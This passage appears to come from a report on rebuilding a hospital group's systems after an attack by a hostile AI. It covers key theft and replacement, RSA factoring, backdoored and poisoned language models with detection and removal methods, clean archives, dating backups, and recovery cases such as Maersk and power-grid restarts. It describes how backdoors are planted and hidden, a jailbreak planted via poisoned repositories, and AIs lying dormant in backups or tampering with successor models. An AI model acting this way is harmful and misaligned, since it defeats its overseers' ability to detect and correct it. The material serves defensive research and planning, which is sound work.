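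In 2023 Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft links to China, did the same to Microsoft's email service. It had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in how the service checked tokens let the key also work for company and government accounts. The group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

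The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. Microsoft had replaced the key by the end of the month. By then, the intruders had been reading mail for at least six weeks.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its 2024 report that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It never automated the process, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. The board also found that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. This is probably the report's most worrying finding for anyone planning a recovery, because a company that doesn't know how a key was taken can't be sure the new one is safe from the same method. The hospital should store its new keys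 on new hardware instead of where it kept the old ones.

### How long a planned replacement takes

Microsoft could act within weeks because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Replacing a key takes much longer when millions of devices belonging to other people have a copy of its public half, even if nobody has stolen anything:

| Planned replacement | New key or certificates created | Switch or expiry | Time |
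|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root key, first change | 2016 | October 2018 | About 2 years |
| DNS root key, second change | April 2024 | October 2026 | About 2½ years |
| Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates | 2023 | June to October 2026 | About 3 years |

ICANN planned the first DNS key change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because of confusing signals in the root server system, according to ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018). The change then went ahead with minimal disruption. The second change took even longer to arrange. According to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, the pandemic kept the key holders from travelling in 2020 and 2021, and ICANN abandoned a key made in 2023 because the hardware storing it was reaching the end of its life.

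The 2026 change happened on schedule on October 11. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN declared it complete four days later while still assessing reports of affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

Some devices missed the change despite the long notice. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) found that a one-year-old router with the maker's latest firmware had only the old key, although the new one had been public for 21 months. The router rejected genuine DNS answers, so some websites failed and others lost their images. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator's report of undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu Linux.

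Most DNS servers learned the new key automatically, by a rule that wouldn't be safe after a theft. They trust a new key once they have seen it signed by the current key for 30 days. A thief with the current key could also sign a successor, and the 30-day wait mainly gives the real owner time to notice and revoke the stolen key.

If the key that signs the DNS root zone is compromised, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) allows ICANN 48 hours to restore essential operations, including making and publishing a new key. Installing the new key on everyone else's equipment would take far longer, and until then the owners must choose between trusting a stolen key and turning off signature checks. DNSSEC-Tools' *Emergency KSK Rollover (KSK Compromise)*, a guide for operators of individual domains, prefers a period without checks, on the grounds that false data with a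 valid signature does more harm.

### PCs that miss the new Secure Boot certificates

The Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in 2026, after 15 years. Microsoft has been distributing the replacements mainly through Windows updates, but on most PCs the computer's maker also has to authorise the new key exchange key. A PC can miss the change if its maker never signed the update, its firmware has a bug, or its version of Windows no longer gets updates.

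A PC left behind in this way still starts, because firmware ignores the expiry date. But it can't receive later fixes for the first stages of startup, including new entries on the forbidden list that only the new keys can authorise. After a planned expiry, the PC loses protection gradually. If an AI had stolen the 2011 keys, every PC left behind would go on accepting the AI's boot programs until somebody changed its settings by hand. A hospital usually has some such PCs, for example one that controls an old scanner.

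### Keys that an attacker can calculate

Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about the cause of the 2023 theft. According to the review board, one was that the intruders had calculated the key with a quantum computer rather than stolen it. There is no evidence that they did, but a key can be compromised this way, and neither a safe nor a key ceremony protects against it.

RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. The public key contains *N* = *p* × *q*, and anyone who finds the primes *p* and *q* can calculate the private key. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit challenge number, which *New RSA number factored* estimates to be about as strong as a 74-bit secret key. On September 19, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (2026). They were found with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and anyone can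 check them by multiplication.

Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, a GPU being the kind of processor that runs most AI models. The time that the best known method needs grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years. That is about a month on 11,000 GPUs, leaving aside the memory needed and a late stage that is hard to divide among machines. A 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, so ordinary computers still can't factor it using this method.

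*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor these keys and also reduced the cost of forging signatures. Owners should treat 1024-bit keys as if a well-funded attacker already had them. The worst case is an old device that checks updates against a 1024-bit public key fixed in its chip. An attacker could forge an update for it without breaking into the manufacturer, and the owner can't install a stronger key.

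The problem spread beyond short keys in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to *post-quantum* cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

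A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is worse than the theft of a key because it affects every key that uses the algorithm, including keys stored in safes and any replacements of the same type. It could also disrupt existing plans. For example, Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the next DNS root key in 2027 using ECDSA, which isn't one of the post-quantum standards.

The security of the main post-quantum standards is also uncertain because they rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judged it far less practical against the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already hopeless, but expected it to improve. The group still recommends switching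 to the new standards. It also encourages combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems that let owners replace a method quickly.

### Signatures made only from hashes

For a root key that has to last for decades, the most cautious choice is a signature that relies on nothing except a good hash function. Other methods already need one, because they sign a file's hash, so this removes an assumption without adding another. Leslie Lamport's version from the 1970s is simple enough to describe in full:

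1. The signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers, which form the private key. The hashes of all 512 numbers form the public key.
2. To sign a file, the signer computes its 256-bit hash. For each bit, the signer reveals the first number of the matching pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
3. The verifier hashes each revealed number and compares it with the public key.

To sign a different file, a forger would need at least one number that the signer hasn't revealed, and finding it means running the hash function backwards. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that for a good 256-bit hash, even with a quantum computer.

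Each key is safe for only one signature, because every further signature reveals more of the numbers. After four signatures, a forger would typically be missing one number from only about 32 of the pairs. Finding a file whose hash avoids the missing numbers would then take about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes.

Signers get around this with the same kind of hash tree that certificate logs use. They generate, say, a million one-time keys and publish only the top of the tree. Each signature includes the one-time public key and 20 hashes that connect it to the top. The slow, inspectable machine could check such signatures with little more than the hash program it already has.

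The signing machine must keep an accurate count of the keys it has used. If technicians restored it from a backup, the count would revert to an earlier value and the machine would reuse some keys, so before it signed again they would have to move the count well past any key it might have used. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard from 2024, avoids the counter by choosing at random from so many keys that repeats are rare and do little harm. Its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA. That would burden a busy website, but it hardly matters for a hospital that signs a few software releases a week.

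## Whether AI models and training data can be trusted again

Once the hospital group has new keys, it can sign an AI model like any other file, but deciding whether it should is harder. Suppose the group uses a language model, an AI that reads and writes text, to summarise patients' notes. People can read the source code of the software that runs the model, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that a training process, not a person, has set. Nobody can tell from reading the weights what the model will do with a particular note.

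An AI model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program. The data is far too large for people to read, and two large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights, so there is usually no equivalent of a reproducible build.

### Swapped weights, poisoned data and hostile teachers

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests usually reveal sabotage. A subverted model may have a *backdoor*, which makes it misbehave only when its input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, where a model pursues an attacker's aims in many kinds of situations without a trigger, though they judged that models at the time couldn't yet do this.

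An attacker who gets in after training can swap the weights for those of another model. A hash recorded beforehand exposes the swap but not *data poisoning*, in which the attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, because a poisoned model is already compromised when its hash is recorded. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on that text, which let users get around the model's safety rules.

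A hostile AI could also have helped train the model or written some of its training data. AI companies already use their models to write code and want them to automate research, so a misaligned model could have many chances to tamper with its successor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse.

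One of their constructions works on any classifier. The attacker adds a check that treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. A valid signature changes the decision. Only the holder of the secret key can produce one, so a tester who tries ordinary inputs will almost never set off the backdoor. Someone who studies the weights might notice the check but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

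Another construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a small network that computes

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*_i cos(2π(*g*_i · *x* + *b*_i)))

Here *x* is the input as a list of numbers, each *g*_i is a list of random numbers, *b*_i is a random shift, and training sets only the *w*_i. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The attacker trains the network honestly but picks a secret list *k* and chooses the "random" lists so that every *g*_i · *k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the network's decision. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and adding 3.5 to the 0.1 gives cos(2π × 3.6), which is about −0.81.

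A tester would have to solve the kind of lattice problem that the main post-quantum standards rely on to tell the doctored lists from random ones. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, not ordinary language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key is less useful than it seems, because people without it can find inputs that fool this network at least as well.

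Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks. Their backdoored models are so similar to honestly trained ones that no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. But the method requires the network's first layer to be random and to stay fixed during training, and the backdoor can only make very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned data can't give an attacker cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to recognise it too. If the trigger is too complicated to learn, the poisoning fails. Kaneko's tests on four language models were consistent with the proof. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor,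 and a hospital will have those only if somebody has already used the backdoor and the logs survive.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers (wrapping around at some maximum, like a clock) but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out. The program is given only random-looking sums, so it will probably get them right even if it always gets *x* + *y* wrong. The chance of an error somewhere in the three steps is at most 45%, so the user can repeat the process with new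 random numbers and take the most common answer.

This works because a known rule connects the answer the user wants to the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows such a rule for summarising a patient's notes, so the hospital can't clean its language model this way.

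### How few documents a poisoner needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without cryptography, by poisoning its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

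A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, too small a share to expect to find by sampling. The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and today's leading models are much bigger, so the number needed for a more dangerous backdoor could be different.

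Removing a backdoor from a model's weights is also difficult. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger changes the language of the output. The parts of the model that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the parts that normally control the output language, so removing them could impair the model in ordinary use.

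### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait, including misaligned behaviour, through data that has no apparent connection with it. Unlike data poisoning, this leaves no harmful text in the data for somebody to find. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to owls, and trained a "student" model on the rest. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students then named owls as their favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% otherwise.

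The effect appears mainly when teacher and student started as the same model, and it may also depend on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which saves computing power by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in small open models. The implications for OpenAI's models, where the effect was most reliable, are less clear because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

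A trait that seems to have faded may still be present in a model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed the owl preference through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers from the one before. Students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the models still showed a shift towards the preference. The percentages come from three chains, two of which the researchers picked because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

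*Subliminal Learning* is a good reason to keep everything a hostile AI wrote out of the training data, including text that looks harmless. But liking owls, the trait that passed through lists of numbers in the paper, is much simpler than wanting to survive a clean-up, and nobody has shown that a complicated plan can pass the same way.

### What the newest detectors can find

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights each, to test detection methods. The most successful method inserted about 24,000 random words and word fragments into test questions, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, which a hospital couldn't do without already knowing it. Three methods that searched for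 the trigger automatically never found it.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner that doesn't need a list of possible triggers. The scanner tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training, then looks for text they share. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, such as signs that the model is working for a hospital.

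Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a clean one:

1. Train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Give both models a larger and more varied set of prompts.
3. Look at the prompts where their internal activity differs most. The clean model has never seen the trigger, so it hasn't learned to imitate the hidden behaviour.

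The difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level for a backdoor that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter. It was only 7 for a backdoor that needed both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy, and prompts that nearly met those conditions scored almost 4. Because related prompts also stand out, the defender can get a clue to the trigger. But the defender needs a clean model to start with, and a set of prompts that happens to include something close to the trigger.

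These methods would be worth running on any suspect model, and the hospital should stop using the model if they find something. But as with the scans of ordinary software described earlier, a model that passes may still have a backdoor.

### Five things to do with a suspect model

| Choice | Main cost | What it assures | If the original model was the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the weights from a stored copy | A few days of checking | Nobody has changed the weights since someone recorded the hash | The culprit is back |
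| Retrain from old data | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | The new model has none of the old weights | The same data and methods may produce the same behaviour |
| Fine-tune (train the existing model a little more) | Usually a small fraction of retraining | Better behaviour in the situations tested | The behaviour may survive out of sight |
| Restrict the model to work that can be checked | Checking, and the loss of other uses | Accepted answers have passed the check | Still useful, if the model can't act without approval |
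| Discard it | A replacement | The deleted copies can't run again | The safest choice, if no other copies remain |

**Restoring** is the obvious choice if the hospital group only suspects that somebody swapped the weights. The restored copy should match a hash recorded on paper before the attack. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so the Precursor, one of the slow machines described earlier, would need about 39 hours to hash it. A match doesn't rule out poisoned training data. Restoring also wouldn't have helped OpenAI in July 2026. As far as anyone knows, the weights it locked away were exactly as training had left them, so restoring them would have brought the same agents back.

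The cost of **retraining** varies widely between models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The largest model in the poisoning experiment had 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, so training it would take about 2 × 10^22 operations. If a GPU does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, retraining that model would cost about $35,000, while retraining one that needed 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, not counting staff or failed runs.

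The training data should come from a snapshot older than the hostile AI, though an old date doesn't rule out poisoning by somebody else. The developer also needs clean training software and a trustworthy source of random numbers, since the hidden backdoor of 2022 required tampering only with the randomness. Several parties could toss coins to produce the starting numbers. If the original model was itself the hostile AI, the developer first has to work out what in its training made it behave that way. For example, if OpenAI retrained on the same records, the next model might also learn the idea of a message board.

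**Fine-tuning** is cheap but gives only weak evidence that a model is safe. In the poisoning experiments, further training on clean data weakened one backdoor only slowly. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against misbehaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger better. The 2022 paper proved that, in theory, an attacker can rewrite any network, at a similar size, so that the standard method of further training doesn't change it at all. Fine-tuning may be a sensible extra step for a model that the hospital already has good reason to trust.

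Operators can use a suspect model without knowing what is in its weights if they restrict it to tasks whose output can be checked. It can write proofs for a proof checker, or suggest a rota that a simple program checks for double bookings. It shouldn't summarise patients' notes unless a doctor reads the notes as well, which removes most of the benefit. The check also has to cover everything that matters. Thousands of rotas may pass the double-booking check, and a hostile model could choose one that leaves the computer room unstaffed on a particular night. Nobody should use the model's answers to train another model, even if they are all correct.

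**Discarding** the model means finding its copies, the models fine-tuned from it, and any models trained on its output. It may also mean discarding the model's work. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that a compromised coding model writes nearly all new American software for nine months before anybody notices the compromise. Companies and the government then have to rewrite enormous amounts of code because they can't tell which parts are safe.

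The hospital group can be strict because it didn't build the model. It could delete its copy and install an older model from another developer, provided that several independent organisations had recorded the older model's hash before the attack. Choosing a different model family also makes it less likely that the replacement has picked up traits from the old model's output, though Vo and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which ordinary text carried a trait between different families. The developer of a model that has attacked people has a harder decision, since it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the weights. It should still keep the model out of service until it can explain the attack, even if further training appears to have stopped the behaviour.

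## Stored clean copies and the order of restoration

Most of the repairs described so far need something that the hospital group must have stored before the attack, such as an old compiler disc or a firmware image from a new PC. Even if the group had stored everything it needed, it would start with a few trusted machines and hundreds of jobs for them, so it would have to decide which jobs to do first.

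### What belongs in the store

| Contents | Use after an attack |
|---|---|
| Source code of every program, and of everything its build downloads | Rebuilding software and checking binaries |
| Build instructions with exact versions and settings | Getting the same binary again |
| The bootstrap seed and early tools, on paper | Starting without an existing compiler |
| Original discs of closed software such as Windows | Reinstalling what nobody outside the maker can rebuild |
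| Firmware images read from each model when it was new | Comparing and rewriting flash chips |
| Spare PCs, disks and flash programmers | Working without suspect equipment |
| Manuals, network plans, phone numbers and an index, on paper | Working while the screens are off |
| Hashes of all the files, on paper | Checking the rest of the store |

With a hash tree like those in certificate logs, one line of 64 digits on a card is enough to check every file in the store.

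The store of clean copies has to meet four conditions. Staff must have written it before the compromise. It must be disconnected from every network, because an AI with administrator access can edit or delete backups it can reach. Technicians must be able to read it without suspect equipment, which rules out tapes that only the old backup server can read. Finally, somebody must have tested it, ideally by trying to build a working system using only the store and a blank machine.

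### Film in the Arctic, an online archive and a tiny operating system

GitHub copied every active public project on February 2, 2020, and had the copy written to film. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* describes the copy as 21 terabytes on 186 reels, stored 250 metres deep in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. Nobody can alter film over a network, and the snapshot is older than any AI agent that could have tampered with it.

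The contents are less suitable. GitHub saved only the latest version of each project, without its history, and left out binaries over 100 kilobytes except in the more popular projects. The snapshot also lacks nearly seven years of security fixes.

Reading the film takes equipment too, since most of the data is compressed and encoded as QR codes. Every reel has a guide readable by eye, in five languages according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. But decoding the data without computers would be "very tedious and difficult", according to the guide, as quoted by IFLScience. GitHub later added the Tech Tree, a set of mostly human-readable works about computers. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes GitHub as calling it more a collection of resources than a guide, because it consists almost entirely of existing works.

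The vault would probably be most useful for comparison. A reviewer with the 2020 version of a program can compare it with today's and read only what has changed.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive founded by the French research institute Inria, is far more complete. By its own count, it holds over 27 billion source files from 421 million projects (Software Heritage, 2026). It also keeps each project's development history, so a reviewer can find out when a suspicious line first appeared. Its sources include Debian's source packages and the main Python package index (Zacchiroli, 2026). Guix already fetches source code from the archive when the original site has disappeared, so retrieval from it is better tested than from most archives.

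The Software Heritage archive doesn't meet the network condition, because people add to it and read it online. Software Heritage's *Archive copies* describes a primary copy that receives new material live, and organisations in Italy and Greece run full mirrors. An attacker who reached all the copies could delete files, but couldn't easily change one unnoticed, because the archive identifies each file by its hash. According to Software Heritage's *Preserving code* (2025), these identifiers became an international standard in April 2025.

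They rely on SHA-1, an old hash function with a known weakness. In 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, wait for the archive to collect the harmless one, and then swap them. Nobody has shown how to make a file that matches the SHA-1 hash of a file somebody else wrote. The hospital group can avoid the problem by copying the source code it needs onto write-once discs now and printing a newer kind of hash for each file.

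Neither archive is a source of Windows installers or manufacturers' firmware, so the hospital has to store those itself.

Two small operating systems by the programmer Virgil Dupras are the most readable. Dupras's *Collapse OS* describes the smaller one, which is for simple computers made from scavenged parts and can assemble itself and install itself on another machine without the internet. Its larger relative, Dusk OS, runs on salvaged modern hardware. Permacomputing's *Dusk OS* puts it at about 10,000 lines of code, or 200 printed pages. According to the project's description, reproduced by Zeus News, Dusk OS can build itself from about 1,000 lines of assembly language and a few hundred lines of Forth, a very compact programming language.

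Dupras designed Collapse OS for use after supply chains collapse, which Collapse OS's *Why?* predicts will happen before 2030. Neither Collapse OS nor Dusk OS, which is unfinished, will run a hospital's software. But a technician could plausibly adapt either one to compute hashes or control a flash programmer, and could read all of its code first.

### How quickly old builds stop working

If the hospital stored only source code, without everything else in the table, it would be unable to rebuild some of its software within a few years. The best evidence is *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026), which tested once-reproducible Android apps, the oldest from 2018, and found that about a sixth could no longer be rebuilt.

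Missing dependencies (other software that the build needed) caused 76% of the failures, and missing source code caused another 10%. The losses grew with age, and the number of apps that anyone could still check halved over five years.

An ordinary user would have had less success than the researchers did. F-Droid doesn't record the environment in which it built each app, so the researchers inferred it from the publication date and recreated four generations of build machine. For the oldest machines, they had to get around expired certificates before they could download anything. A hospital that has just withdrawn its old certificates could expect more trouble of this kind.

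Software can remain buildable for years if the ingredients of each build are described exactly, as they are in Nix. Nanni and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than 99% of Nix packages could still be rebuilt, including some from 2017. The hospital group should therefore store the downloaded dependencies and an image of the build machine, then repeat the build once a year with the machine disconnected from the network.

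### Finding a backup older than the intruder

Investigators tend to date a break-in by its earliest trace, but the intruder may have arrived earlier. SolarWinds' intruders had been inside for months before they tampered with its Orion software. An AI that understood backups could install an implant and wait. If a hospital overwrites its backups after 90 days, an implant that stays dormant for 91 days will be in all of them.

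Keeping copies of widely spaced ages makes waiting much less effective for the AI. Suppose the hospital has 12 copies that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2,048 days old, covering more than five and a half years. If the AI got in *d* days ago, the newest copy from before that date is less than 2*d* days old, so the hospital loses at most about twice as much history as the AI spent inside. Because the copies keep aging, the hospital would need a few extra to maintain this spacing, and all of them would need to be on media that nobody can overwrite.

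An AI can't have tampered with anything before it existed. If investigators know which model attacked them, a disc written before the developer began training that model is safe from it, though the disc could still contain the work of an earlier model or a human intruder.

Technicians can narrow the date further by hashing every program file in successive backups. Each change should match an update published by the software's maker. If one doesn't, somebody had altered the machine by the date of that backup. This method misses implants in firmware and any that arrived inside an official update. Records held by others can also help. For example, the hospital's telephone company may have logs of unusual traffic that the AI could not edit.

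Programs and data can come from different dates. The hospital can install its programs from a two-year-old disc and then load last night's patient records, because a doctor who can't see a recently discovered allergy may do more harm than the AI. Technicians should export the records as plain text and have a short program reject anything in an unexpected format. That keeps out hidden code but not a false dose in a genuine-looking record, so staff also need to compare a sample with pharmacy records, printed letters and what patients report.

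Programs that old also lack recent security fixes, which technicians need to bring in on another disc and install before connecting anything.

### Maersk and the server in Lagos

In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk had to restore almost everything at once after it was hit by NotPetya, destructive malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that it crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes.

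Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) gives the account of Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief. Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked, and the internet telephones and office gates had failed. Microsoft could decrypt infected PCs, but only one at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild.

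The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Windows service that stores every user's account and permissions. Without it, a freshly installed PC cannot check who may log in or what they may open. Maersk had copies on servers around the world, but kept them online to stay in sync, so NotPetya could reach them. One survived because a power cut in Lagos had taken it offline. (Some accounts, including one in The Cipher Brief, place it in Ghana.) The local administrator removed the disk, and the company jet collected them both. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks.

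Maersk still had backups of its other systems, but the index to them was on an infected server. Distributing the clean Windows build was also harder than expected because no shop had enough USB sticks. Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Deloitte sent the build over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it to sticks. About 10,000 people from IBM and Deloitte joined Maersk's technology staff of 2,000, and Maersk trained sales and support employees to set up PCs.

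How long this took depends on what one counts. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes Maersk's chairman as saying that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. CIO Dive adds that he estimated such a job would normally take six months, and that trade fell by only 20% while Maersk worked essentially without computers. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* reports that rebuilding all of the company's technology took five weeks. Banks says the business was not fully back online for three months.

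Maersk's recovery is good evidence about the labour and logistics of restoration, but weak evidence about whether a stored copy can be trusted. NotPetya destroyed data, which made the time of its arrival obvious, and the hardware and firmware were fit to reuse. If an AI had spent six weeks in the network, the disk from Lagos would probably have contained the AI's accounts too. The hospital group also shouldn't rely on a power cut to preserve a copy of its directory. It could write the directory to a disc every month and lock the disc away.

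### Restarting a power grid

Maersk also had electricity while it recovered. If governments have cut the power to contain an AI, the grid has to come back before almost anything else. Restarting a grid from nothing is a good model for any restoration in which each part needs another part to be working first.

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems. After a complete blackout, operators therefore carry out a *black start*:

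1. A station that can start from batteries or a diesel generator begins producing power. This is often a hydroelectric station, which needs little more than an open gate.
2. Operators send its power along a single line to a larger station, which uses it to start.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks. Supply and demand must stay closely matched, or the frequency drifts and the generators disconnect to protect themselves.
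4. Other regions do the same separately. Before joining two regions, operators match their voltage, frequency and timing, since a bad connection could damage equipment and black out both.

Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after the blackout of April 28, 2025. Spain drew some of the power it needed from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, and restored its transmission network in about 16 hours.

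A clean rebuild is much like restarting a power grid. The slow, inspectable computer, like the hydroelectric station, can start without help and only needs to be big enough to start something bigger. Teams in several hospitals can work separately, then compare hashes before connecting their networks. An organisation that the AI never reached can save the others a lot of time, as France did for Spain.

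Dependencies can also form a loop. Grid control rooms need computers and telephone networks, which need electricity, and the batteries at many mobile phone masts last only hours. People can break the loop by doing one of the jobs by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and damaged the firmware of devices that linked substations to the control rooms. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours by closing the switches manually, but repairing the control systems took months.

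Gruetzemacher adds that if a power cut stopped the AI, operators could disconnect the networks before restoring power, so that any surviving copies cannot communicate when they restart. Restarting after such a shutdown should require two people with physical credentials.

### What governments would restore first

Government plans tend to list essential services without ranking them. The US emergency agency FEMA groups them into eight "lifelines": safety and security; food, water and shelter; health care; energy; communications; transport; hazardous materials; and water systems. Officials then rank them according to the disaster. Separate continuity rules from 2017 require federal agencies to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and keep them going for a month. These plans suit a hurricane better than an attack on every region at once, because they depend on help from places that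 are still working.

Gruetzemacher would focus recovery on governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains, and warns against restoring services in a way that concentrates power in too few hands. The paper doesn't work out the order in which to restore the four areas.

The RAND exercise on rogue AI agents, run by Smith and colleagues, comes closest to a rehearsal. In its scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learned that AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide. Before they learned this, participants favoured steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

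Once they knew about the hostile AI, participants in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical services such as finance, food and health care. Only one group pointed out that nobody could coordinate these backups over telephone networks that the AI had probably compromised, so trusted communications would have to exist already. That point deserves more weight than it received, because organising even 50 technicians without a telephone is hard.

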